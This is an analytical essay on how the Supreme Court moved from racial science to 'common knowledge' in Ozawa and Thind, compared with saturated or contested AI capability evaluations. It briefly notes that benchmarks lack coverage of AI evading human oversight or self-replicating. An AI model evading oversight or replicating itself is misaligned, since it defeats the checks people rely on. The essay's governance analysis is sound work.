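# Common knowledge in place of failed science: the 1922–1923 rulings on whiteness and contested AI capability evaluations

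## The question, the two kinds of test, and how each can fail

The racial prerequisite cases, heard in US courts between 1878 and 1952, decided whether applicants for naturalization were eligible by race. Congress had limited naturalization almost entirely to "white persons" and, from 1870, people of African descent. To decide who was white, some judges relied on the racial science of the day and others on what ordinary people supposedly knew. The Supreme Court took up the question twice. On November 13, 1922, in *Takao Ozawa v. United States*, it held that a man born in Japan was ineligible because he was not Caucasian. On February 19, 1923, in *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (reprinted in History Matters' *Not All Caucasians Are White*), it held that a man from India was ineligible even though some scientific authorities classed him as Caucasian, and that judges were to go by "the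 understanding of the common man".

The justices decided *Ozawa* in 1922 and *Thind* in 1923, though people often call both "the 1923 rulings". The distinction matters a little because the justices still noted in *Ozawa* that scientific authorities supported the result, and they set the science aside only in *Thind*. In *White By Law*, Ian Haney Lopez (1996) calls the two approaches "scientific evidence" and "common knowledge". A common-knowledge test decides a classification by what ordinary people supposedly believe, without expert evidence.

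AI companies and governments also face a classification problem. The large developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of ability such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes the frameworks of this sort at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers have also used a cruder stand-in for ability, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

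Measuring a model's ability is harder than counting computation, which is fairly easy. It requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether the model could give serious help with a severe harm. These tests have become less informative, partly because of saturation, which means that models score so high that the results no longer separate safe levels of ability from dangerous ones.

An authority must classify a person or a model before the experts can settle a dispute over their method. Declining to decide doesn't help, because the applicant then remains an alien and the model is either released or not. Might a regulator or a court with unreliable capability tests rely on common knowledge instead, as the justices did in 1923? If so, would two officials reach the same finding, would it be right, and could the company affected do anything about it?

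### Reliability, validity and contestability

Suppose a town must label each of its ten old footbridges safe or unsafe. Two judges label the bridges separately, and each calls four unsafe. They agree on eight of the ten, calling the same three unsafe and the same five safe, so their rate of agreement is 80 percent.

Reliability is the degree to which the same case gets the same answer from different judges or at different times. The simplest measure of it is the rate of agreement, but this somewhat overstates reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each condemned four in ten bridges at random would still agree 52 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here the judges agree 80 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or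 about 0.58.

Now give both judges the same handbook, whose only rule is that rust means danger. Four of the bridges are rusty, so both judges condemn those four and pass the other six. They agree on all ten. Then an engineer piles sandbags on the bridges and finds that one rusty bridge and three clean ones are unsafe. The judges were right about only four of the ten bridges, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their reliability was perfect, but their validity was very poor because they were measuring rust instead of safety. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

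Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because when two judges differ about a bridge, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas judges who agree may both have made the same mistake.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, puts the distinction in terms of error: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error a problem of validity. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write both into one equation for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule:

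s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the publicly visible score and q is the model's real quality, which nobody observes directly. ξ is bias, a predictable gap between the two, which can arise when test questions leak into the training data. ε is random noise, and B depends on how well the questions distinguish current models. Esposito and Zhang call B "validity", which is confusing because B affects only the noise in this equation, unlike validity as usually defined. For a given real quality, the variance of the score is Var(ξ) + σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of ε.

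A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest ones. A fixed benchmark therefore loses B as models improve, and its scores get noisier. Raising B again shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Similarly, adding more judges in the footbridge example, however many, would average out their individual mistakes but not a mistake they all took from the handbook.

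The race cases contain a real example of the handbook problem. In the early cases, racial science and popular belief agreed, and judges cited both. Haney Lopez argues that neither measured human variation and that both merely reported social beliefs about race. If he is right, their agreement did not confirm either one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point about AI systems that assess people. Several indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias, so their agreement counts as support only if someone can explain why they measure the property in question.

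Scientific tests can fail on both reliability and validity. The authorities the justices consulted in Thind counted anywhere from four to twenty-nine races, a plain failure of reliability. With AI, validity is often the harder problem. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. These results are compatible, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying out laboratory work, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. But a regulator who relied only on the written task would be more alarmed than one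 who relied on the trial.

A set of tests can also omit dangerous capabilities altogether. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. The tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage. Scores on such a collection are no evidence about those three abilities, even if models score consistently.

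Common knowledge fails differently. People agree about the easy cases, which tends to make it look reliable, but nobody brings the easy cases to court. Ozawa's lawyers complained about both kinds of test in 1922. They argued that if "white" was a term of ethnology, the authorities conflicted so badly that applicants would be treated unequally, and that if judges used the shifting definition some had adopted, the law would depend on "the whim of the particular judge or court".

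Contestability is the practical ability of an affected party to learn the grounds of a determination, answer them and obtain a review. A determination is an official or company finding that a person or model falls in a category, with consequences attached. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Mukundan and colleagues ask for reasons, authoritative review and correction. They add that the burden of proof belongs to the institution, which should not make people disprove unsupported claims about themselves.

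Both of these works concern decisions about individuals, but the footbridges show why the idea applies more widely. If the town condemns a bridge for rust, its owner can hire the engineer with the sandbags and show that the rule is bad. Even a poor scientific test has a written method that an outsider can challenge. But if the town's reason is that anyone can see the bridge is unsafe, the engineer has nothing to test. Thind faced the same problem. He relied on the link between "white" and "Caucasian" that the justices had drawn in Ozawa, and lost when they moved to a standard that made his scientific authorities irrelevant.

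### Four substitutes for a failed test

Informal judgement is a conclusion that someone draws from impressions, without a fixed procedure or scoring rule. The phrase is too loose to be much use here, because people apply it to at least four different things, one of which isn't really informal.

Lay common knowledge is what ordinary people supposedly believe. An agency would be relying on it if the agency declared a model dangerous on the grounds that any sensible person who had seen it work would say so.

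An official's impression is the view of one or a few officeholders, formed from briefings and their fears about what might happen. A possible example comes from June 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models. Reuters (2026) reported that he did so because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence, about a possible way around one model's safeguards. The order had no interagency review, and S&P Global (2026) reported an under secretary's testimony that it required none. There could still have been a technical test behind the order, but a company in Anthropic's position can't easily tell whether the government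 is acting on a test result or a worry.

Insiders' opinion comes from the people who build the model or work with it every day. In early 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, and the company based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, called this sort of thing "relying on vibes", though he thought Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards and that every other company's system was worse. Insiders know far more about a model than the common man does, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

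Structured judgement is expert opinion gathered by a procedure fixed in advance, with stated probabilities and a check on past accuracy. For example, each expert might separately write down the chance that a novice with the model could complete a given task, and the organizer would later compare the forecasts with what happened. Unlike a show of hands, a staff survey could become structured judgement if it worked this way. The finding would still rest on human opinion, but outsiders could see how the organizer reached it and how accurate the experts had been before.

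Lay common knowledge is the closest of the four to the 1923 test, and the justices said they were applying it, but they asked no laypeople. They wrote that the average man "knows perfectly well" that there are profound differences between a Scandinavian and an Indian, and offered no survey or witness as evidence. The 1923 test was thus partly an official's impression, since it relied on the justices' own belief about what everybody believed. A regulator who banned a model because "everyone knows" it is dangerous would be doing much the same thing. A company that polls its engineers would be using a different test, with different weaknesses.

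Institutions can also avoid judging the thing in question. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines how the New York court system handles AI tools for legal work. The court system's official documents repeatedly call for error rates and independent testing that don't exist. The paper argues that when legal institutions can't find the evidence, they fall back on procedures such as training mandates, checklists, review duties and approval workflows. A lawyer can complete all of these steps without anybody learning how often the tool is wrong.

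### An analogy, and who has drawn it

This report draws an analogy between the race cases and AI testing because in both, an authority must classify while its experts disagree. The subject matter differs. The naturalization cases decided whether people could become citizens, using a racial category with no natural boundary. After Thind, the government stripped citizenship from some Indians who already had it. A capability evaluation concerns a product, and whether that product can help someone make a virus is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish.

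Another difference makes the common-knowledge test look worse for AI than it did in 1923. The justices were interpreting a statute, and they reasoned that "white persons" were "words of common speech and not of scientific origin", so popular usage was the proper guide to what Congress had meant. Even someone who finds the statute odious can accept popular usage as evidence of what a popular word means. A regulator cannot defend a finding about what a model can do this way, since public opinion has no effect on whether the model can break into a bank's computers. Ordinary views are more relevant to the wording of a threshold, because how much help counts as "serious" is partly a question of values. This contrast is an inference from the reasoning in Thind, and the justices were not considering such questions.

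As of December 2026, no author, court or regulator appears to have compared the 1923 test with AI capability evaluations, though a student note or legal brief could easily have escaped notice. Scholars have made other comparisons. In an essay on AI evaluations as a governance tool, Abdu and Jacobs examine how evaluations are described in the language of technical standards. They argue that AI companies use this metaphor to make their own expertise look legitimate.

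Some writing about AI mentions the two rulings, but it concerns how software classifies people. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) cites both in a short history of American racial categories, as part of its argument that designers shouldn't treat race as a fixed property of a person. The closest work to this report's comparison is Fanna Gamal's *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (California Law Review, April 2026), which opens with Thind's case. Gamal argues that programmers use a "racial common sense" much like the judges' to decide that a variable such as a zip code stands in for race, and that the law seldom makes them defend that common sense.

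## 1878 to 1923: how US courts moved from racial science to common knowledge

In 1790 the first US naturalization law opened citizenship to "any alien, being a free white person", but Congress did not define "white". In 1870 Senator Charles Sumner tried and failed to remove the racial limit, and Congress instead extended naturalization to people of African birth or descent. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ozawa*, the compilers of the Revised Statutes of 1873 accidentally left out the words "free white persons", and Congress restored them in an 1875 act that corrected errors in the compilation. This mattered because judges later disagreed about whether "white" had its 1790 meaning or its 1875 meaning, and some applicants counted as white under only one of them.

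Most applications left no written opinion. Haney Lopez reports that more than a million people became citizens under the racial limit between 1907 and 1920, but only fifty-two prerequisite cases appeared in the law reports in the whole period to 1952. The reported cases are probably the doubtful ones, plus some in which a government lawyer chose to object.

### Science and popular speech agree

The first was *In re Ah Yup*, in which Judge Lorenzo Sawyer refused citizenship to a Chinese applicant in California in 1878. Sawyer admitted that nobody is literally white and that the people called white come in every shade. But he thought the phrase "white person" had acquired "a well settled meaning in common popular speech", and that this meaning excluded the Chinese. He also cited Webster's dictionary, which gave the eighteenth-century German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach's division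 of mankind into Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay races. Blumenbach classed the Chinese as Mongolian, so they did not count as white under his scheme either.

The two reasons were not independent, because Sawyer defined the popular meaning of "white person" by the scientific category. He claimed that anyone who used the phrase would mean "a person of the Caucasian race", and Judge Deady quoted his account of popular usage two years later in the U.S. Circuit Court's *In re Camille*. Sawyer took the scientific category from Webster's, a household reference book. According to *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* (2024), the Hawaii judge who ruled against Ozawa in 1916 remarked that probably only the Bible circulated more widely in the United States than Webster's. Ordinary Americans may therefore have learned their racial categories from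 the same page that Sawyer cited.

Deady's own case was harder because Frank Camille, who had a white Canadian father and an Indian mother, fit neither Blumenbach's categories nor those of popular speech. Deady looked at Ohio voting decisions that had counted a man as white if he was "nearer white than black", and concluded that a man of exactly half Indian descent didn't qualify. He also had a default rule that citizenship was a privilege and judges should not go beyond "what is plainly written". Such a rule lets a judge decide without the scientific or popular test, but always against the applicant.

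In 1894 Judge LeBaron Colt refused a Japanese applicant in *In re Saito*, a Massachusetts case. He too thought science agreed with the popular habit of sorting races by color. John Wigmore, a law professor who had taught in Japan, objected in print that the Japanese had no racial connection with the Chinese. So educated people already disagreed about the classification, but this did not trouble the judges much while the best-known authorities supported the popular view.

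### 1909: the two tests come apart

Applicants from western and southern Asia ended this agreement. Haney Lopez dates the break to 1909 and attributes it to new patterns of immigration and changes in anthropology. The leading anthropologists classed Syrians and Indians as Caucasian, while the popular view was that they were not white. Judges had to choose between science and popular opinion, and the lower courts split almost evenly.

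In *In re Najour* (1909), Judge Newman of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of Georgia relied largely on racial science to admit Costa George Najour, a Syrian from Mount Lebanon, to citizenship. His scientific source was a recent book by the ethnologist A. H. Keane, whose Caucasian race was "white and also dark" and stretched from Europe and North Africa to India and Polynesia. Newman concluded that the statute referred to race, not color. He supplemented Keane's book with his own look at Najour, whom he found "not particularly dark".

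The government relied on popular opinion in *In re Halladjian* (1909), heard in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts. Its lawyers opposed the naturalization of four Armenians, arguing that "the average man in the street" could not define a white person but would easily assign a Turk or a Syrian to the yellow race. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Thind* fourteen years later, but Judge Lowell rejected it. He observed that some of the petitioners would pass unnoticed in western Europe. He also found it contradictory for the government to exclude the native peoples of Asia but admit Jews, whose origin was Asiatic.

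Lowell then turned to the ethnologists. He wrote that no court could "get a thorough education in ethnology" in a reasonable time, and that his knowledge was second- or third-hand. Still, nine authors he had picked "quite at random" all classed Armenians as Caucasian, not Mongolian.

He also searched colonial and federal census classifications from 1698 onwards for evidence of how Americans had used the word "white". He found that it was a "catch-all" for everybody the census did not list under another heading. In 1790 that meant everybody except Black people and Indians, and the federal census counted even the Chinese as white until 1860. Lowell admitted the Armenians and left open whether somebody might prove that the meaning had since narrowed, "if proof be admissible". A census form is weak evidence of ordinary speech, since officials design it, and the country had very few Asian residents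 to classify in 1790. But the government could have countered the census evidence with something better, whereas nobody can check what an imaginary man in the street would say. Haney Lopez writes that no court after 1909 used both rationales. Lowell's opinion fits that description badly, because he relied on both the ethnologists and usage.

Bhicaji Balsara was a New York merchant and a Parsee, a member of a community near Bombay whose ancestors had come from Persia some 1,200 years before. A judge of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York admitted him to citizenship in *In re Balsara* (1909), partly so that the government could appeal and obtain an authoritative reading of the statute. On appeal, in *United States v. Balsara* (1910), the government argued that Congress in 1790 had meant only people from the nations then sending immigrants, such as England, Germany and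 France. Judge Ward replied that this would absurdly exclude Russians, Poles, Italians and Greeks, and that the government had therefore stretched its own theory to cover all of Europe. He read "white" as "Caucasian" and admitted Balsara. He conceded that the congressmen of 1790 had doubtless never heard of a Caucasian race but did not think this mattered, whereas the Supreme Court gave it great weight in 1923.

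In *In re Akhay Kumar Mozumdar* (1913), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington took its racial category from science but relied on the applicant's own testimony, without any measurements, to place him in it. Mozumdar, who came from northern India, first appeared without a lawyer, and Judge Rudkin refused to naturalize him because the testimony was thin and his appearance left the judge in doubt. Rudkin then asked a local lawyer to help and heard the case again. Mozumdar now testified that he was a high-caste Hindu "of pure blood", that caste rules prevented intermarriage, and that high-caste Hindus considered themselves Aryans. Rudkin quoted a historian who thought that the castes had mixed a great deal over the centuries, and he admitted that courts had to take such testimony largely on trust and might be deceived, but he naturalized Mozumdar.

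Mozumdar also testified that, unlike him, most Indians in the United States were Sikhs of mixed blood. Thind was a Sikh, though the courts would describe him as a high-caste Hindu.

Other judges disagreed about Indians, so an Indian's eligibility for naturalization depended on where he lived. A federal judge in Pennsylvania refused an Indian applicant in 1917, in *In re Sadar Bhagwab Singh*. In *In re Singh* (1919), Judge Bledsoe of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found the Pennsylvania reasoning "inconclusive" and followed *Balsara* in considering Mohan Singh's application.

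### The Syrian cases

Syrians had the same trouble, and in their cases judges on both sides claimed to be giving "white" its ordinary meaning. In *Ex parte Shahid* (1913), Judge Henry Smith of South Carolina considered the case of a 59-year-old Syrian whose color he compared to walnut. Smith dismissed ethnology. He thought "Caucasian" was a loose term that had become popular in the slavery debates of 1830 to 1860, and that "Aryan" was worse, since it would exclude Jews, Magyars, Finns and Basques. He also warned that it would be "most unfortunate" to leave the matter to judges' "ocular inspection".

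Smith defined "white persons" by geography, as the people whom Americans of 1790 had known as white, which in his view meant Europeans and their descendants. He admitted that this was not very logical as ethnology, and claimed only that it was "capable of uniform application". He had conceded the definition's validity and was defending its reliability. That defense was fairly good, since two judges who knew where an applicant's family came from would usually agree. He refused Shahid on personal grounds without settling the general question. Shahid spoke little English and had answered yes when asked whether he was a polygamist or disbelieved in organized government, apparently because he did not understand the questions.

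Smith applied his rule to refuse to naturalize another Syrian, George Dow, in *Ex parte Dow*. After other Syrians asked for a rehearing, he refused Dow again in *In re Dow* (1914), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of South Carolina. He added that exclusion should humiliate a Syrian no more than it did an educated Chinese or Japanese person.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the lower court in *Dow v. United States* (1915). Judge Woods was willing to assume that Americans in 1790 had thought only Europeans were white. But Congress had re-enacted the phrase in 1875, and by then, he wrote, the "generally received opinion" was that Syrians were white. Blumenbach's work had appeared in English in 1807, and later writers had agreed with him about Syrians.

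Woods and Smith both assumed that the words meant what people had generally understood by them, but Smith looked to 1790 and Woods to 1875, and they reached opposite results. Woods's evidence of general opinion was odd because it consisted mostly of books by ethnologists, some of them published after 1900, too late to show what people thought in 1875.

The judge in *In re Mudarri*, a Syrian case of 1910, had already found both methods unreliable. No modern theory of race had won general acceptance, he wrote, and sorting people by ethnological race was "almost or quite impossible". The alternative was to follow popular usage, but that varied between generations and parts of the country. He admitted the applicant to citizenship and hoped that Congress would say more clearly what it meant, but Congress did not do so.

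### Ozawa

Takao Ozawa came to California from Japan in 1894, graduated from Berkeley High School and spent nearly three years at the University of California. After the 1906 earthquake he moved to Honolulu and worked as a clerk for a sugar company. He wrote his own petition for citizenship in 1914. He spoke English at home, his children attended American schools, and the government conceded that he was well qualified in every respect but race.

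Judge Clemons denied Ozawa naturalization in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *In re Takao Ozawa* (1916). Clemons had a file of fourteen Japanese immigrants whom other courts had naturalized, the earliest in 1896, two years after *Saito*. He relied on dictionaries, encyclopedias and the earlier cases, and he also cited William Elliot Griffis, an American writer on Japan who had argued for decades that the Japanese were white. *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* traces how Clemons quoted selectively from Griffis's 1907 book so that it seemed to concede that the Japanese were Mongolian. Ozawa's later lawyers apparently did not know the book and never corrected the error, and California's attorney general repeated it to the Supreme Court. A scientific test gives a party something to challenge, as argued in the first section, but the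 party still needs to know the literature to challenge it.

The appeal reached the Supreme Court in 1917 and waited five years, because the government did not want to offend Japan during the war or the naval disarmament talks that followed. When the justices heard it in October 1922, Ozawa's lawyers made several arguments that were hard to reconcile. They said that a 1906 naturalization law had replaced the racial limit altogether. If it had not, they argued, "white" in 1790 had meant "not black", and if the word referred to race, the dominant strains of the Japanese had "Caucasian root stocks". The government replied that the men of 1790 had offered citizenship to people of their own kind, and that the classification included everyone "commonly called white". It urged the justices not to tangle their common sense "in a web of theory".

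Justice George Sutherland, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that the 1906 law had left the racial limit in place. It did not matter whom Congress had meant to exclude in 1790, he wrote, because the statute listed those it included and so excluded everyone else. He rejected skin color as the test of who was "white", since some Anglo-Saxons are darker than some members of the "brown or yellow races". The test was therefore racial, and Sutherland noted that courts since *Ah Yup* had almost always taken "white person" to mean a member of "what is popularly known as the Caucasian race". He concluded that Ozawa was clearly not Caucasian.

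That phrase could mean either the people the public calls Caucasian or the ethnologists' Caucasian race, with "popularly known as" applying only to the name. On the next page Sutherland dropped the qualifier and wrote that "white person" was synonymous with "a person of the Caucasian race". He added that "numerous scientific authorities" supported the result and that he saw no need to review them. But he also described a "zone of more or less debatable ground" between the clearly eligible and the clearly ineligible, where eligibility would be settled case by case.

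The opinion must have encouraged Indian applicants. The decisions Sutherland cited with approval included *Mozumdar* and the 1919 *Singh* case, in which courts had read "white" as "Caucasian" and classed Indians as Caucasian.

### Thind's argument and the answer to it

A federal judge in Oregon had granted Thind citizenship over a naturalization examiner's objection, and the government sued to cancel it. The judge dismissed the suit on a motion, without a trial, and the appeals court sent two legal questions to the U.S. Supreme Court. The first, according to *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), was whether "a high caste Hindu of full Indian blood" from Amritsar in the Punjab was a white person.

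Thind's lawyers assumed that "white" and "Caucasian" were synonyms, which seemed safe after *Ozawa*. They then cited many ethnologists and philologists to show that the upper castes of the Punjab were Aryan and therefore Caucasian. They anticipated the objection that people can learn a language without being related to those who first spoke it. They replied that the Aryans had conquered India, that conquerors keep their own language, and that caste had then kept the Aryans from mixing with the conquered. The lawyers accepted the racial hierarchy and sought a better place in it for high-caste Hindus, writing that a high-caste Hindu looked on marriage with India's aboriginal people as a white American looked on marriage with a Black American.

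Sutherland, again writing for the Supreme Court, began by qualifying his equation of "Caucasian" with "white" fourteen weeks earlier. The words had been synonyms for the purposes of Ozawa's case, he explained, but they were "not of identical meaning". The statute used only "white persons", which were words of common speech, and its framers in 1790 had probably never met the word "Caucasian". The scientific sense of "Caucasian" was also unclear, so substituting it for the statute's words would only exchange "one perplexity for another". Judges should therefore use "Caucasian" in its popular sense, which was "not clearly defined to be sure" but narrower than the scientific one.

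His next argument, about ancestry, is a good one and perhaps the best in the opinion. A Scandinavian and an Indian might share a remote ancestor, but most Americans in 1790 believed that everyone descended from Adam. If common descent were enough, the word "white" would have excluded nobody. Race in the statute therefore had to refer to living people who now shared certain characteristics, whatever their ancestors had been.

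Sutherland next wrote that "Aryan" described languages, and that millions of Black Americans spoke English without becoming racially English. "Caucasian" was in "scarcely better repute", because Keane had included Polynesians and some dark-skinned peoples of Africa, which would astonish the average white American. Blumenbach counted five races, Keane four and the French anthropologist Joseph Deniker twenty-nine. They probably disagreed, Sutherland wrote, drawing on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, because human varieties "run into one another by insensible degrees". Even on Thind's own theory, the Aryans of the Punjab had intermarried with others to some extent.

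Sutherland then returned to the statute. He wrote that its framers had in mind immigrants from the British Isles and northwestern Europe, and that Americans had received the Slavs and "dark-eyed, swarthy" southern Europeans who came later as kin. He held that the statute's words should be read as the common man understood them, and that on this reading Indians were not white. For this last step he relied on "familiar observation and knowledge": Indians looked different from the groups Americans commonly recognized as white, their children would too, and "the great body of our people" instinctively rejected the idea of assimilating them. He disclaimed any suggestion of racial inferiority. He also mentioned that Congress had barred immigration from India in 1917 and was unlikely to want as citizens people it would not admit as immigrants.

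### Whether either argument is enough

Sutherland combined two arguments, either of which could be true without the other. The first was that Congress had used ordinary words in the statute, so they should be read in their ordinary sense. The second was that the science had failed, because its authorities could not agree on how many races there were or who belonged to them. Even if every ethnologist had agreed that Indians were Caucasian, Congress might still not have used "white" in that sense. The ethnologists' disagreements would also have been a problem if Congress had written "Caucasian" in 1790.

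The argument from meaning is enough to establish the rule, and the pages on Keane and Deniker are needed only to stop Thind from relying on *Ozawa*. But the argument doesn't decide the case, because someone still has to find out what the ordinary meaning was. Lower-court judges had started from much the same premise and reached three different answers. Sawyer thought ordinary people meant "Caucasian", and Smith thought they meant "European". Lowell's census records suggested that they meant everyone without another label, which on the 1790 figures would have included Thind.

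Sutherland didn't settle on a date for the meaning of "white" either. He began with the men of 1790, moved on to the white population at the time of the 1875 re-enactment, and finished with what the great body of Americans recognized, in the present tense. He also counted the descendants of southern and eastern Europeans in the white population of the 1870s, which is doubtful because most such immigrants arrived after 1880. Including them was hard to reconcile with the 1790 meaning, so he needed a later one. He may well have been right that few Americans in any of these periods would have called a Punjabi white, but he didn't show it.

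The argument from failed science is weaker. The count of races is the most quotable part of the opinion, but it had little bearing on Thind's case, because people who disagree about the number of races can still agree about a particular group. Two geographers can dispute whether there are five continents or seven and still agree that Portugal is in Europe. Lowell had noticed in 1909 that his ethnologists used different schemes but all classified the Armenians the same way. According to Haney Lopez, the leading anthropologists also agreed that Indians were Caucasian. This point has limits, since a scheme with twenty-nine races may have no Caucasian race to agree about, and the intermarriage that Sutherland described was a fair reason to doubt the claim of unmixed descent.

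Even if the science had failed, it would not follow that the common man was right. A judge could have followed Deady and refused anyone whom the statute did not plainly include. He could have preferred Smith's geographical rule because it was easy to apply, or admitted the applicant and asked Congress to clarify the law, as in *Mudarri*. Sutherland's explanation for the failure also works against his conclusion. If human varieties shade into one another imperceptibly, the common man must be applying a convention rather than seeing a sharp natural boundary that the ethnologists missed. A convention can settle what a word means, but it is a poor basis for asserting "unmistakable and profound differences" between peoples.

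A regulator whose AI capability tests had failed could borrow only one argument from the courts, that the science had failed. That argument is a reason to distrust the experts, but it doesn't justify trusting anyone else instead.

All nine of the opinion's footnotes cite an encyclopedia, a government dictionary of races or Keane. None documents the beliefs of the average American, which were supposed to decide the case. Sutherland could fairly use Keane's admission that the Caucasian division was "the most debatable field" in anthropology to show that experts disagreed. But the same footnote reproduces Keane's reasons for keeping the group together anyway, and Sutherland never answers them. Keane was also the authority behind the Georgia ruling that Najour was white.

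### Prejudice or plain reading

Haney Lopez thinks that the justices abandoned science because it had stopped confirming what white Americans believed. When anthropologists could not show that Syrians and Indians were nonwhite, he argues, judges should have questioned whether race was a natural fact. But they were too sure that it was, and so "the courts began to disparage science" instead. On his account, the justices thought common knowledge reflected real physical divisions rather than mere convention. They believed that ordinary people were good amateur naturalists who could see these divisions, and they were frustrated that the professionals could not.

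The timing supports his account. Sutherland accepted the scientific authorities without review in November 1922, when they agreed with the result, but reviewed them at length and found them inadequate in February 1923, when they disagreed with it. Ethnology had not changed in the fourteen weeks between the rulings. The justices also already knew that the authorities conflicted, because Ozawa's lawyers had complained about it in the earlier case. The language about what people "instinctively recognize" fits that account too, since a judge who was only defining a word would not have needed it.

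He overstates the reversal a little. The *Ozawa* opinion already contained the phrase "popularly known as" and a reference to a zone of debatable ground, and the government had already asked the justices to go by what people commonly called white. His larger claim, that the choice of common knowledge "convincingly demonstrates" the social origin of racial categories, is also weaker than the rest of his case, because a court's choice of a test cannot prove what race is. Several generations of ethnologists failed to find the boundaries of whiteness, and that is much better evidence for his claim.

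A defender of the justices would say that courts ordinarily give common words their common meaning. Thirty years earlier, in *Nix v. Hedden*, the Supreme Court had classed the tomato as a vegetable for tariff purposes, although botanists call it a fruit. Congress in 1790 could not have adopted a scientific vocabulary it had never heard of. A rule tied to ethnology would also have let the law change whenever ethnologists revised their classifications, and would have made Keane's Polynesians white. On this view, the injustice was in the statute, which only Congress could fix, and Thind's lawyers were asking the justices to exploit a technical term that had slipped into the case law through Webster's dictionary.

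This defense of the rule is persuasive, but it doesn't excuse the way the justices applied it. If ordinary usage decides a case, a court should want evidence of that usage, and the *Thind* opinion has almost none beyond a sketch of who immigrated when and an inference from the 1917 immigration law. Lowell had shown in 1909 that a judge could at least look for such evidence. The plain-reading defense also doesn't easily explain why the Court's approach changed in the fourteen weeks between the rulings, because "white" was just as much a word of common speech in November, when the justices still welcomed scientific authorities. Haney Lopez's explanation accounts for that change better. Both can be partly right, since the justices had a respectable rule available and seem to have adopted it when the science led to a result they did not like.

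Sutherland declined to say which other peoples of Asia, if any, were white. He preferred to leave the words as they were and wait for particular cases, so lower-court judges had to work out what the common man believed about Armenians, Arabs and other applicants.

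## 1923 to 1952: how the common-knowledge test worked in practice

The government first used *Thind* against Indians who were already citizens. The naturalization law let the government's lawyers sue to cancel a certificate that had been "illegally procured", even without fraud. They argued that every Indian's certificate was illegal because no Indian had ever been white. Secretary of State Charles Hughes agreed in a 1924 letter (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Howard)*), calling such naturalizations "void ab initio", or void from the start.

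Estimates of how many people lost their citizenship vary. *The Making of Modern US Citizenship and Alienage* (Dhillon, 2023) reports that more than seventy Indians had naturalized between 1908 and 1923, and that after *Thind* the naturalization authorities released the files of sixty-nine of them to government attorneys. Hughes knew of about fifty suits in 1924, of which about fifteen had already ended in cancellation. In November 1927 a British minister told Parliament of about thirty cancellations (Hansard, 1927). *United States of America vs. Vaishno Das Bagai*, by the historian Erika Lee (2023), gives a total of over fifty and mentions other estimates of around fifty and sixty-four. Lee's total is probably the best, because the lower figures date from years when many suits were still pending.

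Vaishno Das Bagai came to San Francisco from Peshawar in 1915 with his wife Kala and their three sons. He owned a home and opened a shop, Bagai's Bazaar. To support his citizenship application, he obtained three certificates from his home district stating that he was a high-caste Hindu of Aryan origin, which was good evidence under the scientific test that many judges then used. In February 1924 the U.S. attorney filed a complaint alleging that Bagai had called himself white although he "well knew" that he was not. Lee calls the charge absurd, since Bagai had applied years before the Supreme Court ruled. Judges had sided with five of the six Indian applicants whose cases produced published opinions between 1909 and 1920.

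Bagai apparently never answered the complaint, and he lost his citizenship in 1925. California barred aliens ineligible for citizenship from owning land, so he had to give up his property, including the shop. In 1928 the government refused him a passport to visit relatives in India. He killed himself that year, leaving a public letter in which he asked, "Is life worth living in a gilded cage?"

### Pandit's defense

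Sakharam Ganesh Pandit, an Indian-born lawyer in California, first fought a citizenship cancellation on behalf of Akhay Kumar Mozumdar, whom Judge Rudkin had naturalized in 1913. Pandit argued that Mozumdar had deceived nobody and that the 1913 judgment had settled the matter, but he lost.

When the government sued Pandit himself, he relied on equitable estoppel, arguing that it would be unjust to take away his citizenship after he had built so much of his life on it. He had joined the California bar in 1917, practiced law and bought 320 acres with his wife. She was white, and their marriage was lawful only because California had counted him as white too.

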